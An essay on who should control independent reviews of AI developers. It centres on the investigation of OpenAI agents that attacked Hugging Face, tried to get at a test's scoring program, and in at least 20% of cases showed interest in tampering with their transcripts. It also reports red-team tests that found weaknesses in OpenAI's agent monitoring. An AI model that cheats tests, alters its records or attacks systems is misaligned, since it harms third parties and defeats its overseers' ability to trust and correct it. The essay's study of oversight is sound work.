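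Some of these errors consistently favored the agents under investigation. Wijk said the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often adopted the agents' reasoning, according to a New York Times story carried by The Indian Express. A tendency to accept the agents' explanations would make the whole account too charitable, whereas random errors might have partly cancelled out over 1,300 transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that the researchers didn't think it had deceived them but had no way to confirm this. Having a model from another developer reread a random sample of transcripts would at least have tested for a bias specific to GPT-5.6 Sol.

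Some findings depend more on the AI analysts than others do. The reviewers had a good way to check the reconstructed times of the agents' actions. They could hide a known time and see how closely their method recovered it. In about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the hidden time, though the worst was about nine hours off. The tests worked best where known times were close together, so errors elsewhere may have been larger.

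The conclusion about the agents' motives was checked much less. OpenAI had announced in July that its models were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scoring program worked, which suggests a more elaborate kind of cheating. They based this on AI analysts' labels of the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. Of these, 97 gave reasons related to the scoring program, and 89 gave reasons related to solutions or records of earlier attempts. When an analyst had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or earlier records for about 30%.

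Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to inspect these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want records of earlier attempts either for the answers in them or for clues about scoring. The agents that joined in that hour may also have differed from those that started the attack. The labels are decent evidence that information about scoring was a common motive, but weaker evidence that it mattered more than the answers.

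Definitions affected the figures too. A search of the full set found that at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and counted some attempts to tamper with the scoring program, were around 50%.

Checking only the cases a search flags can't reveal the ones it missed, which was a further weakness of the searches for rare behaviour. One search looked for agents that considered warning a human about what was happening. It returned ten cases, of which the reviewers judged between three and six to be genuine, and the agent didn't give the warning in any of them.

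The reviewers ran 12 searches over the full set but didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them. They believed that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. They also thought an investigation like this would have been impossible in six days without AI.

### Two judgements of the review

Critics complained mainly about OpenAI's control over the investigation. The New York Times story carried by The Indian Express charged that OpenAI had "dictated the terms" of the investigation, limited it to a single week of activity and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. They could study the agents' logs only while they were there.

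One critic was Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works. He told the newspaper that the review had covered a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem. The reviewers' seven questions covered neither of those subjects, so even a perfect investigation within the agreed terms would not have addressed his concerns.

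Two other experts, Arnold and Llerena, made a broader objection in remarks quoted by Common Dreams. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion. They wanted a federal body that could compel a company to provide documents and testimony.

The reviewers thought the exercise set an "excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, including the models' raw reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered their questions. After the reviewers showed that its first selection was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and confirmed their result with a larger test of its own. If OpenAI had wanted only a favourable report, it could have let them publish in early August on the basis of 30% of the attack-related activity.

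Their report also gave the public details that OpenAI's didn't. OpenAI's report covered the whole two months but in less depth. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's report, objects that it quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues could quote some, but OpenAI limited their public version to 30 direct excerpts, while the private version had more than 100.

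Praise from the reviewers is weaker evidence than praise from people who didn't need OpenAI's cooperation again. The reviewers acknowledge in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and negotiations over redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

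The reviewers changed emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments but don't identify the passages affected, so readers can't correct for the changes. Emphasis and tone are easier to soften than a count such as 99 messages in 100. The same caution applies to the reviewers' description of OpenAI as "very forthcoming", which no outsider can check against the requests that OpenAI turned down.

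## Who should decide what is reviewed

Setting the scope of a review involves several decisions, and the same party needn't make all of them. OpenAI set the dates for the Hugging Face review and chose the first set of transcripts, but the reviewers contributed most of the questions and drew their own samples from the message board.

Someone has to choose the reviewers, the questions, the dates, the systems, the records and the staff whom reviewers may interview, and someone has to pay for the review. If the wrong party makes even one of these decisions, the review can be misleading. Suppose a supplier runs a refund assistant that gives 100 answers a day. In the first ten days of June, 20% of its answers are wrong. The supplier then repairs a fault, and the error rate falls to 5% for the other 20 days, which makes 10% for the month. An independent reviewer chooses the question, draws answers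 at random and takes no money from the supplier, but the supplier sets the review to start on June 11. Without making a mistake, the reviewer will report an error rate of about 5%, half the rate for the full month.

The supplier should not choose the start date, because it could foresee which date would make it look good. This applies even if it doesn't mean to deceive anyone and sincerely thinks that only the repaired assistant matters.

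A developer that chooses which systems are reviewed can also offer its public model when the problem lies in one that only its staff use. Interviews matter because employees know about records that a reviewer wouldn't think to request. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Payment has a slower effect, because a reviewer who wants another contract has a reason not to upset the client.

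### The case for the developer, and its limits

The developer knows what its systems do, which logs they keep and which oddities have an innocent explanation. The Hugging Face reviewers depended on OpenAI's staff to copy the agents' message board and to search for more transcripts. Outsiders who choose records without the developer's help may waste days on the wrong ones.

A developer also holds information that could hurt other people if it leaked. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Outside reviewers can be attacked too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure, though it believes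 they obtained nothing sensitive.

Developers can also refuse most outside review because it is voluntary, so reviewers who insist on controlling everything may get nothing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to share non-public information about their internal AI agents. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The public would probably have learned much less if METR had demanded terms that the four companies wouldn't accept.

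However, the developer benefits when a review finds only minor problems, and it can best predict which records will lead to that result. It can also bias a review by accident, as OpenAI did when its first search found only about 30% of the attack-related activity.

The developer's knowledge of its systems and its need for confidentiality justify less control over review than developers often take. Its knowledge is a reason to have it explain the systems and list its records, but someone else can choose which records to review. Confidentiality is a reason to control where reviewers work and what they take away. Reviewers can work on the developer's computers in its offices and choose the records themselves without taking any away.

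Sometimes the reviewer needs secrecy, because a developer that knows the test questions can prepare for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Both sides can therefore keep some information secret without the developer choosing the tests.

### Outside reviewers and regulators

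An outside reviewer can investigate areas the developer hadn't considered or would rather avoid. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found a number of new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier in the year and found several. Both companies had good reason to look for these weaknesses themselves, so outside review evidently helped.

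But outside reviewers have interests of their own. An organisation set up to study catastrophic risks may pass over ordinary errors that affect more people, and one that hopes to be invited back may avoid questions that would annoy the developer. Reviewers also have limited time. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, commenting in Global Security Mag on Anthropic's decision to admit six METR staff, argued that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects that reading as many documents as an employee does while also designing tests will use up most of their capacity, and that important things will go unreviewed. Limited capacity is a good reason for reviewers to set priorities carefully and sample at random, but a weak reason to let the developer set the priorities.

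A regulator can compel a company to answer questions, unlike a volunteer or a reviewer invited by the developer. It can also put the same questions to every company, so that no developer gains by choosing a lenient reviewer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. In a lawsuit, the state can ask a court to order the company to produce documents that Wijk and colleagues had no power to demand.

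Legal investigations also have drawbacks. They may take years, and they usually focus on whether a company broke the law, so they may not explain why a model misbehaved. Employees who might talk freely to a visiting researcher will be more guarded with an official who could penalise their employer. Governments also buy AI systems and want their national companies to succeed, so a regulator isn't necessarily neutral. Regulators also need staff who can read an agent's transcript, and AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

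### The people affected

Someone harmed by an AI output has the best claim to choose their own case for review. They may also have evidence that the developer lacks. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's own forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and the company contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible. Investigators could compare Hugging Face's records with OpenAI's account.

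An affected party usually sees only part of the problem, however. A rejected job applicant can point out the line in their CV that a program misread, but can't tell whether it misread other people's. Some applicants never learn that a program was involved. A company that has suffered a break-in may also prefer questions about the attacker to questions about its own defences. Letting affected people add cases and questions to a review makes use of what they know, but if they set the whole scope, it would become a review of complaints, with the same distortions as appeal figures.

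### Choosing at random

Random sampling lets reviewers estimate the failure rate, and when it is done properly, nobody can influence which outputs are picked from the list. However, someone still has to choose the question reviewers will answer and the list of outputs to sample from, and a random sample often misses rare failures.

Reviewers can also be assigned at random. The best-known test of this took place in Gujarat, a state in western India, where some factories had to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a system that assigned auditors at random, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

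The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Other technicians repeated a random selection of the auditors' pollution measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

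Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new one, they were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. The new system changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

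Reviewers of AI face the same basic conflict of interest, though their reward may be access to models rather than payment. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organisation accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. An unpaid evaluator still has a reason to be lenient if it needs a company's permission for its next project. A legal right of access would remove that reason, which a central fund would not do.

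Repeat checks should also work for AI review. A second team could judge a random sample of transcripts without knowing the first team's verdicts. Disagreements would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, because a chimney's dust emissions have a correct value, while two honest reviewers may differ over whether an agent meant to deceive someone. Known cases like those described earlier would help show whether a disagreement came from carelessness or ambiguity.

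Random assignment is harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do much the same job. There are only a few leading AI developers, and the organisations able to review them have different skills, so random assignment might send specialists in biological weapons to inspect monitoring software. A regulator could instead choose at random among the teams qualified for a particular job, if there were more than one. Gujarat's factories also had to accept their assigned auditor and faced a regulator that could punish them, whereas a developer in a voluntary scheme can refuse to be reviewed.

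### METR's two proposals

METR published its proposal for investigating AI incidents on July 28, 2026, the day before it agreed terms for the Hugging Face review. It wanted companies to log cases of serious misbehaviour by agents and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead those investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

According to The Decoder's summary of the proposal, investigators would run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. They would have the complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct what happened, and could interview staff. They would also use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper investigation, the developer could remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. METR accepted that a full investigation might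 take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

The Hugging Face review was much closer to the narrow version because it included neither experiments on the research model nor a search of its training data.

In October, METR proposed a method for *alignment assessments*, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends and what the worst plausible outcomes would be if it didn't. Because no incident prompts these assessments, reviewers have no known event to work backwards from and need freedom to explore. According to Mother Jones, METR wanted reviewers to see roughly as much of the company's code and infrastructure as an employee working on the same problems would, including training code and simulation tools.

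That standard lets a developer withhold some information. An employee who studies model behaviour doesn't normally see customers' payment details or the company's legal advice, and an outside reviewer wouldn't need them either. But the employee can look through records without guessing in advance which will matter, and can ask a colleague about anything odd.

### Anthropic's terms with METR and Accenture

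Anthropic came close to that standard by giving a METR team employee-like access, which it announced on October 15 had begun. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can assess the company's risks, incidents, and safety practices. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

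METR can therefore choose much of its own evidence. If a new question comes up partway through a review, it can pursue it without first negotiating for more records. Anthropic still decides whether to have evaluators and which organisations get this much access. So far only METR has the highest of three levels, while others, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews on stricter terms.

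Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's level of access, but METR works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners. The public also doesn't see all the evidence that METR sees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

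The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

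In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. The Gujarat results support their argument, since factories there also chose and paid their auditors. Accenture might answer that it is too large to depend on one client and can supply many more people than a small nonprofit, which would help with the volume problem Krell raised. But its joint business with Anthropic does better if customers trust Claude, so Accenture could profit from a favourable review even if it did the review for free.

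Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess. That rules out one obvious conflict of interest but does not exclude commercial partnerships. A stricter rule would exclude any evaluator whose other income depends on sales of the developer's products, but it would rule out many of the large firms with staff available.

### OpenAI's four agreements

After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining model behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens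 inside a model when it runs.

The table compares four of the agreements by who controls the evidence.

| Agreement | What the reviewers examine | Who chooses the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | METR, using much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | METR, but only within that run and the agreed access |
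| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI selects the models, data and staff |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |

Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR can choose its own priorities, searches and experiments within the largest run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. That freedom is valuable, but it has the same limit as the reviewer's freedom to sample refund answers after June 11. If the misbehaviour arose in an earlier run, METR won't find its origin however well it searches. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. According to the newsletter thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. METR and OpenAI have provisionally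 agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Together they will have roughly 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The team will look for attempts to undermine safeguards during training, testing and internal use, and ask whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind them.

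However, Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio reports that if another employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This restriction is serious because the person most likely to approach an outsider is someone with a worry the company hasn't dealt with. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees.

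Permission may not be enough. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to dismiss them, their former colleagues may now hesitate to tell a visitor anything that isn't clearly approved. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled that he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised access.

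*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". From early December, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks working with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI covers the cost of computing but does not pay Transluce.

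Two of Transluce's terms partly make up for OpenAI's control. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) cites testimony by a committee member, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. The committee therefore has some power, but it is still part of the organisation under review, and the same group doubts that the nonprofit's oversight is independent enough.

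Goodfire's terms are the vaguest. Its researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training and help debug them, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire will publish some findings. thezvi considers this close to contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public will learn little from it about whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

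None of the four agreements gives evaluators employee-like access. Von Arx pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the evaluators will focus on checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers an evaluator's main job. OpenAI responds that there are no agreed standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. A pilot with limited access is a reasonable start, but it falls short of what Altman promised in September.

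### What the law requires

These agreements are voluntary. So is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies committed in September to independent external auditors. A company that breaks the accord faces embarrassment but no legal penalty under it. Binding rules exist, but most cover only part of the problem.

| Rule | Who can decide what | Applies from |
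|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | A person can demand human review of certain fully automated decisions | May 25, 2018 |
| EU Digital Services Act | A user can contest a platform's moderation decision, and qualified staff must supervise the outcome | February 17, 2024, for most platforms |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Large developers choose whether to use outside evaluators, and must disclose how far they did | January 1, 2026 |
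| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A person can demand human review of significant automated decisions | February 5, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, enforcement for general-purpose models | The European Commission can demand information, test a model and appoint experts | August 2, 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must commission independent audits | January 1, 2028 |

The European Commission has the strongest of these powers over developers. It can request documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task. If the documents are not enough to establish whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk that could spread across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission therefore decides which model is reviewed, on what question and by whom. It can then require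 the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

Illinois will require regular audits instead of waiting for a regulator to act. According to MINT Research, SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. A developer that picks and pays its auditor has the same conflict of interest as a factory in Gujarat had before the experiment. The law will make audits harder to avoid, but it won't remove that conflict unless Illinois also controls how developers choose and pay auditors, or has somebody recheck the auditors' work.

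California's law on frontier AI requires disclosure but no audit. The state's privacy regulations are stricter about cybersecurity at businesses that handle a lot of personal data. Auditors of these businesses may not base their findings mainly on management's assurances and must rely on evidence such as documents, tests and interviews. The first audit reports are due in April 2028. A similar rule for AI audits would have stopped an auditor from simply accepting OpenAI's statement that nothing critical happened before July 7.

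European and British law give individuals rights to human review of automated decisions. Under the EU's data protection law, a person can generally refuse a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the denial of a loan. Where a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, they can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Since February 2026, British law has given organisations more freedom to automate decisions that don't rely on sensitive data, but people can still ask for human review afterwards.

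A company might try to avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever the machine suggests. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The test in British law is likewise whether a person was meaningfully involved. An employee's approval is poor evidence of meaningful involvement, because people often accept wrong suggestions from machines.

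Both rights let someone choose one case for review but do not give them access to other people's cases for comparison. An applicant may win an appeal against a faulty program while it continues to reject other applicants.

### A workable division of the decisions

A sensible division gives each decision to someone who knows enough to make it but has little to gain from how it affects the result. The developer still takes part in every decision, mostly by supplying information.

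| Decision | Who makes it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The reviewer, starting from a published list, with additions from people affected | Adds questions but can't remove any |
| Dates | The reviewer, starting before the first known sign of trouble | Supplies a timeline of known events |
| Systems | The reviewer | Supplies a full inventory, including internal models |
| Records | A random draw for measuring, the reviewer for searching | Lists all the records and gives written reasons for withholding any |
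| Staff to interview | The reviewer, who can also hear from anyone who comes forward | Says who worked on what |
| Reviewer | A regulator or other outside body, from a pool of qualified teams | Can object on grounds of security or conflicts of interest |
| Payment | A common fund, with the fee fixed in advance | Contributes under the same rules as other developers |

The developer can still withhold confidential transcripts under this scheme, but it must do so openly. Suppose a reviewer draws 50 transcripts at random from a complete list, the developer withholds five, and the reviewer finds two failures in the other 45. The sample's failure rate is then 4% if all five withheld transcripts are sound and 14% if all five are failures. If the developer had secretly replaced those five before the draw, the reviewer would have reported 4% without knowing that anything was missing. Transluce's plan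 to publish the requests that OpenAI declines would let readers take the refusals into account in a similar way.

The problem with this scheme is that developers can refuse it. Outside Europe, few laws can yet make them accept a reviewer they didn't choose. Suppose six developers would accept a review on their own terms, but only two would accept these stricter ones. Insisting on the stricter terms would leave the public knowing nothing about the other four, and the two that accepted would probably be those with the least to hide. A weak review of all six might prevent more harm. The Hugging Face reviewers learned far more by accepting a narrow scope than they would have by refusing it.

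Until more laws give outsiders a right of access, reviewers will have to let developers make some of these decisions. Restricting a review to narrow questions or a short period does less damage than leaving out records, because reviewers can disclose those restrictions, while missing records are much harder for readers to detect. Reviewers should therefore bargain hardest for a complete list of records, a random sample from it and the right to publish every refusal. A developer can grant all three without revealing what any withheld record contains.

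## Reporting a limited review, and reading one

A report on a narrow review can still be honest if readers can see how narrow the review was, but often they can't. For example, a company could truthfully announce that "independent experts reviewed the outputs and found no serious problem" whether the experts checked a random sample of everything the system produced or spent an afternoon on examples the company picked.

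### What the report should include

Readers need nine facts to tell a strong review from a weak one.

| What reviewers should state | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| The population, with dates | A claim about every output that rests on one month or one product |
| The selection rule, and who applied it | Favourable picking, or verification bias if people checked only flagged outputs |
| The reviewed set, with the number of outputs people read themselves | A few human verdicts behind what looks like a large review |
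| Coverage, and how they measured it | Failures in records they never received |
| The number of unclear cases, and how they counted them | A total that somebody improved by choosing the treatment afterwards |
| Time spent, and any unfinished work | Failures they missed because they hurried or left hard cases until last |
| Payment and other benefits | Leniency from reviewers who want more work or access |
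| Exclusions, and who asked for them | A gap that readers mistake for a clean result |
| Who could change the text, and what they changed | Softer conclusions or missing evidence |

Readers can use some of these facts, such as the number of unclear cases, to work out how far off the result could be. Nobody can calculate how much free access or a lawyer's comments changed a conclusion, so readers who learn of either can only be more cautious about the conclusion.

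Wijk and colleagues put most of these facts in the opening pages of their report on the Hugging Face attack. They used curly brackets to mark where they had to paraphrase a model's reasoning because OpenAI limited direct quotation. They also said that they hadn't seen OpenAI's own report before publication and hadn't checked its claims. Without that statement, readers might have assumed that the outside investigators endorsed OpenAI's report, since it drew partly on their work.

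Reviewers can easily forget to include the dates of a review, though adding them takes little effort. METR's report on four companies' internal agents gives its assessment window, February 16 to March 16, 2026, above the summary. Anyone who reads the report at the end of the year can immediately see that it predates the companies' newest models.

### Rewriting the claim

Suppose the sentence about independent experts comes from the company in the earlier example, whose automated judge flagged 800 of 10,000 outputs. The experts drew 200 of the 9,200 unflagged outputs at random and found nothing seriously wrong with any of them. As before, this puts the upper limit at about 1.5%. The company could then write:

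> Two outside reviewers read 200 outputs, drawn at random from the 9,200 that our automated judge did not flag. They found no serious problems, as defined in our published rules. With 95% confidence, at most about 1.5% of the 9,200 (138 outputs) had a serious problem that these reviewers would have recognised. They did not review the 800 flagged outputs.

The last sentence may matter most, because if 60% of the flagged outputs are bad, the company has about 480 bad outputs that readers of the original announcement would not have suspected.

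The 1.5% limit covers only problems that the reviewers would have recognised. If a test with known cases shows that they catch only 75% of serious problems, the limit for all serious problems rises to about 2%, or 184 outputs. Unclear verdicts can raise it further. If the reviewers found no definite problems but couldn't decide about six of the 200 outputs, and all six had serious problems, the limit would be almost 6%.

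Now suppose the company chose the 200 outputs. The reviewers do the same work and reach the same verdicts, but the company can claim much less:

> We chose 200 of the 9,200 outputs that our automated judge did not flag. Two outside reviewers read those 200 and found no serious problems. They cannot estimate how common serious problems are in the other 9,000, and they did not review the 800 flagged outputs.

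The 1.5% limit was valid only because the 200 outputs were drawn at random. If 5% of the 9,200 outputs were bad, a random sample of 200 would miss all of them only about once in 30,000 draws, but a company that knew its outputs could easily pick 200 good ones. It might do so unintentionally, because an employee looking for typical examples will probably skip the strange ones.

A company could also choose the 200 outputs it considered most dangerous. A clean result would then be encouraging, but only to readers who believed the company had looked hard for bad outputs. The company should therefore disclose in its report that it chose the outputs, and explain how.

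### How auditors report a restricted scope

Financial auditors can't always examine everything they need to, and they have standard wording for reporting this. International Standard on Auditing 705 (ISA 705) covers cases in which an auditor can't get enough evidence, perhaps because a fire destroyed the records or managers wouldn't let the auditor watch a stock count. The auditor then considers whether any errors that might have gone unnoticed could be *material* and *pervasive*. Errors are material if they could influence people who rely on the accounts. They are pervasive, roughly speaking, if they could affect items throughout the accounts, or just a few items that make up a large part of them.

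If the possible errors are material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a *qualified opinion*, approving the accounts "except for" the part in doubt. If they are both material and pervasive, the auditor gives a *disclaimer of opinion*, stating that there wasn't enough evidence to form one. An auditor who has enough evidence and concludes that the accounts are badly wrong gives an *adverse opinion* instead.

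An AI reviewer judging a specific claim could use the same wording. Suppose a company claims that fewer than 2% of its assistant's 10,000 answers contain a serious error. The company withholds some answers, and reviewers read all the rest and find serious errors in 1% of them.

| Answers withheld | Highest possible error rate | What the reviewers could write |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5% | "Fewer than 2% of the answers contain a serious error." |
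| All 1,000 answers to business customers | 10.9% | "Except for answers to business customers, which we could not examine, fewer than 2% contain a serious error." |
| 6,000 answers of every kind | 60.4% | "We could not examine enough answers to give an opinion on the company's claim." |

ISA 705 has extra rules for restrictions that managers impose on an audit after the auditor has accepted the job. The auditor must ask them to lift the restriction, and must tell the company's board if they refuse. If the restriction could leave pervasive errors undetected, the auditor must resign where that is practical and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole also can't give a favourable opinion on one part of them in the same report, so the company has no favourable opinion to quote.

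That last rule would suit many AI reviews badly. A company's accounts form a single whole, but the Hugging Face reviewers had seven separate questions and could answer some much better than others. A separate opinion on each would have been more useful. They could have given a qualified opinion on the order of events, excluding the days before July 7, when they relied almost entirely on OpenAI's account. They would have had to disclaim an opinion on the role of training, which was out of scope. Their first report warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, which was in effect a disclaimer on everything.

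Standard wording also helps people who read many reports notice when an auditor departs from it. AI evaluators have begun to work on something similar. Transluce plans to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

### Who can change the text

Reviewers can disclose these limits only if their agreement with the developer allows it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI required outsiders to get its approval before publishing results from pre-release tests. OpenAI also had the final say over its *system cards*, the documents it publishes about new models, though it showed evaluators any summary of their work before publication. Readers should therefore treat a system card's description of outside testing as the developer's own account.

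Three arrangements from 2026 differ mainly in what OpenAI could remove and whether the reviewers could tell readers about it.

| Review | What the public gets | What OpenAI can remove | What reviewers can disclose about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | A post with results and conclusions | Legally, any conclusion about risk that depends on non-public information | METR described OpenAI's rights and reported that its conclusions hadn't changed |
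| METR and Redwood Research's test of OpenAI's monitoring | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Sensitive information | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| Apollo Research's pilot | Two reports on methods, conclusions and limits | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How removals affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

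In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with three very different time horizons, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the post for confidential information but not interfere with METR's judgements about safety. METR reported that OpenAI's review did not change the post's conclusions or tone. But METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information. It therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

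METR's assurance is good evidence that OpenAI didn't soften this post. The legal right matters more to someone reading many evaluations together. Suppose a company arranges ten evaluations and blocks the reports on the two with alarming results. The other eight reports may all be accurate, but the public will see eight good results out of eight. Evaluators can make this harder to hide by announcing each evaluation when it starts, so that outsiders notice if no report follows.

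METR and Redwood Research accepted tighter limits when they tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents from July 21 to August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The two researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on October 22. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted, though they could in some earlier work. They expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

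The summary is still credible on its main point, that the monitoring system had weaknesses, because OpenAI had reason to prefer a better result. It is much weaker evidence of how serious they were, since readers can't tell whether the worst details are missing. It also supports no conclusion about the present system, because the evaluators assessed the version that existed up to July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. A reader should therefore treat the weaknesses as the evaluators' finding and the repairs as OpenAI's claim.

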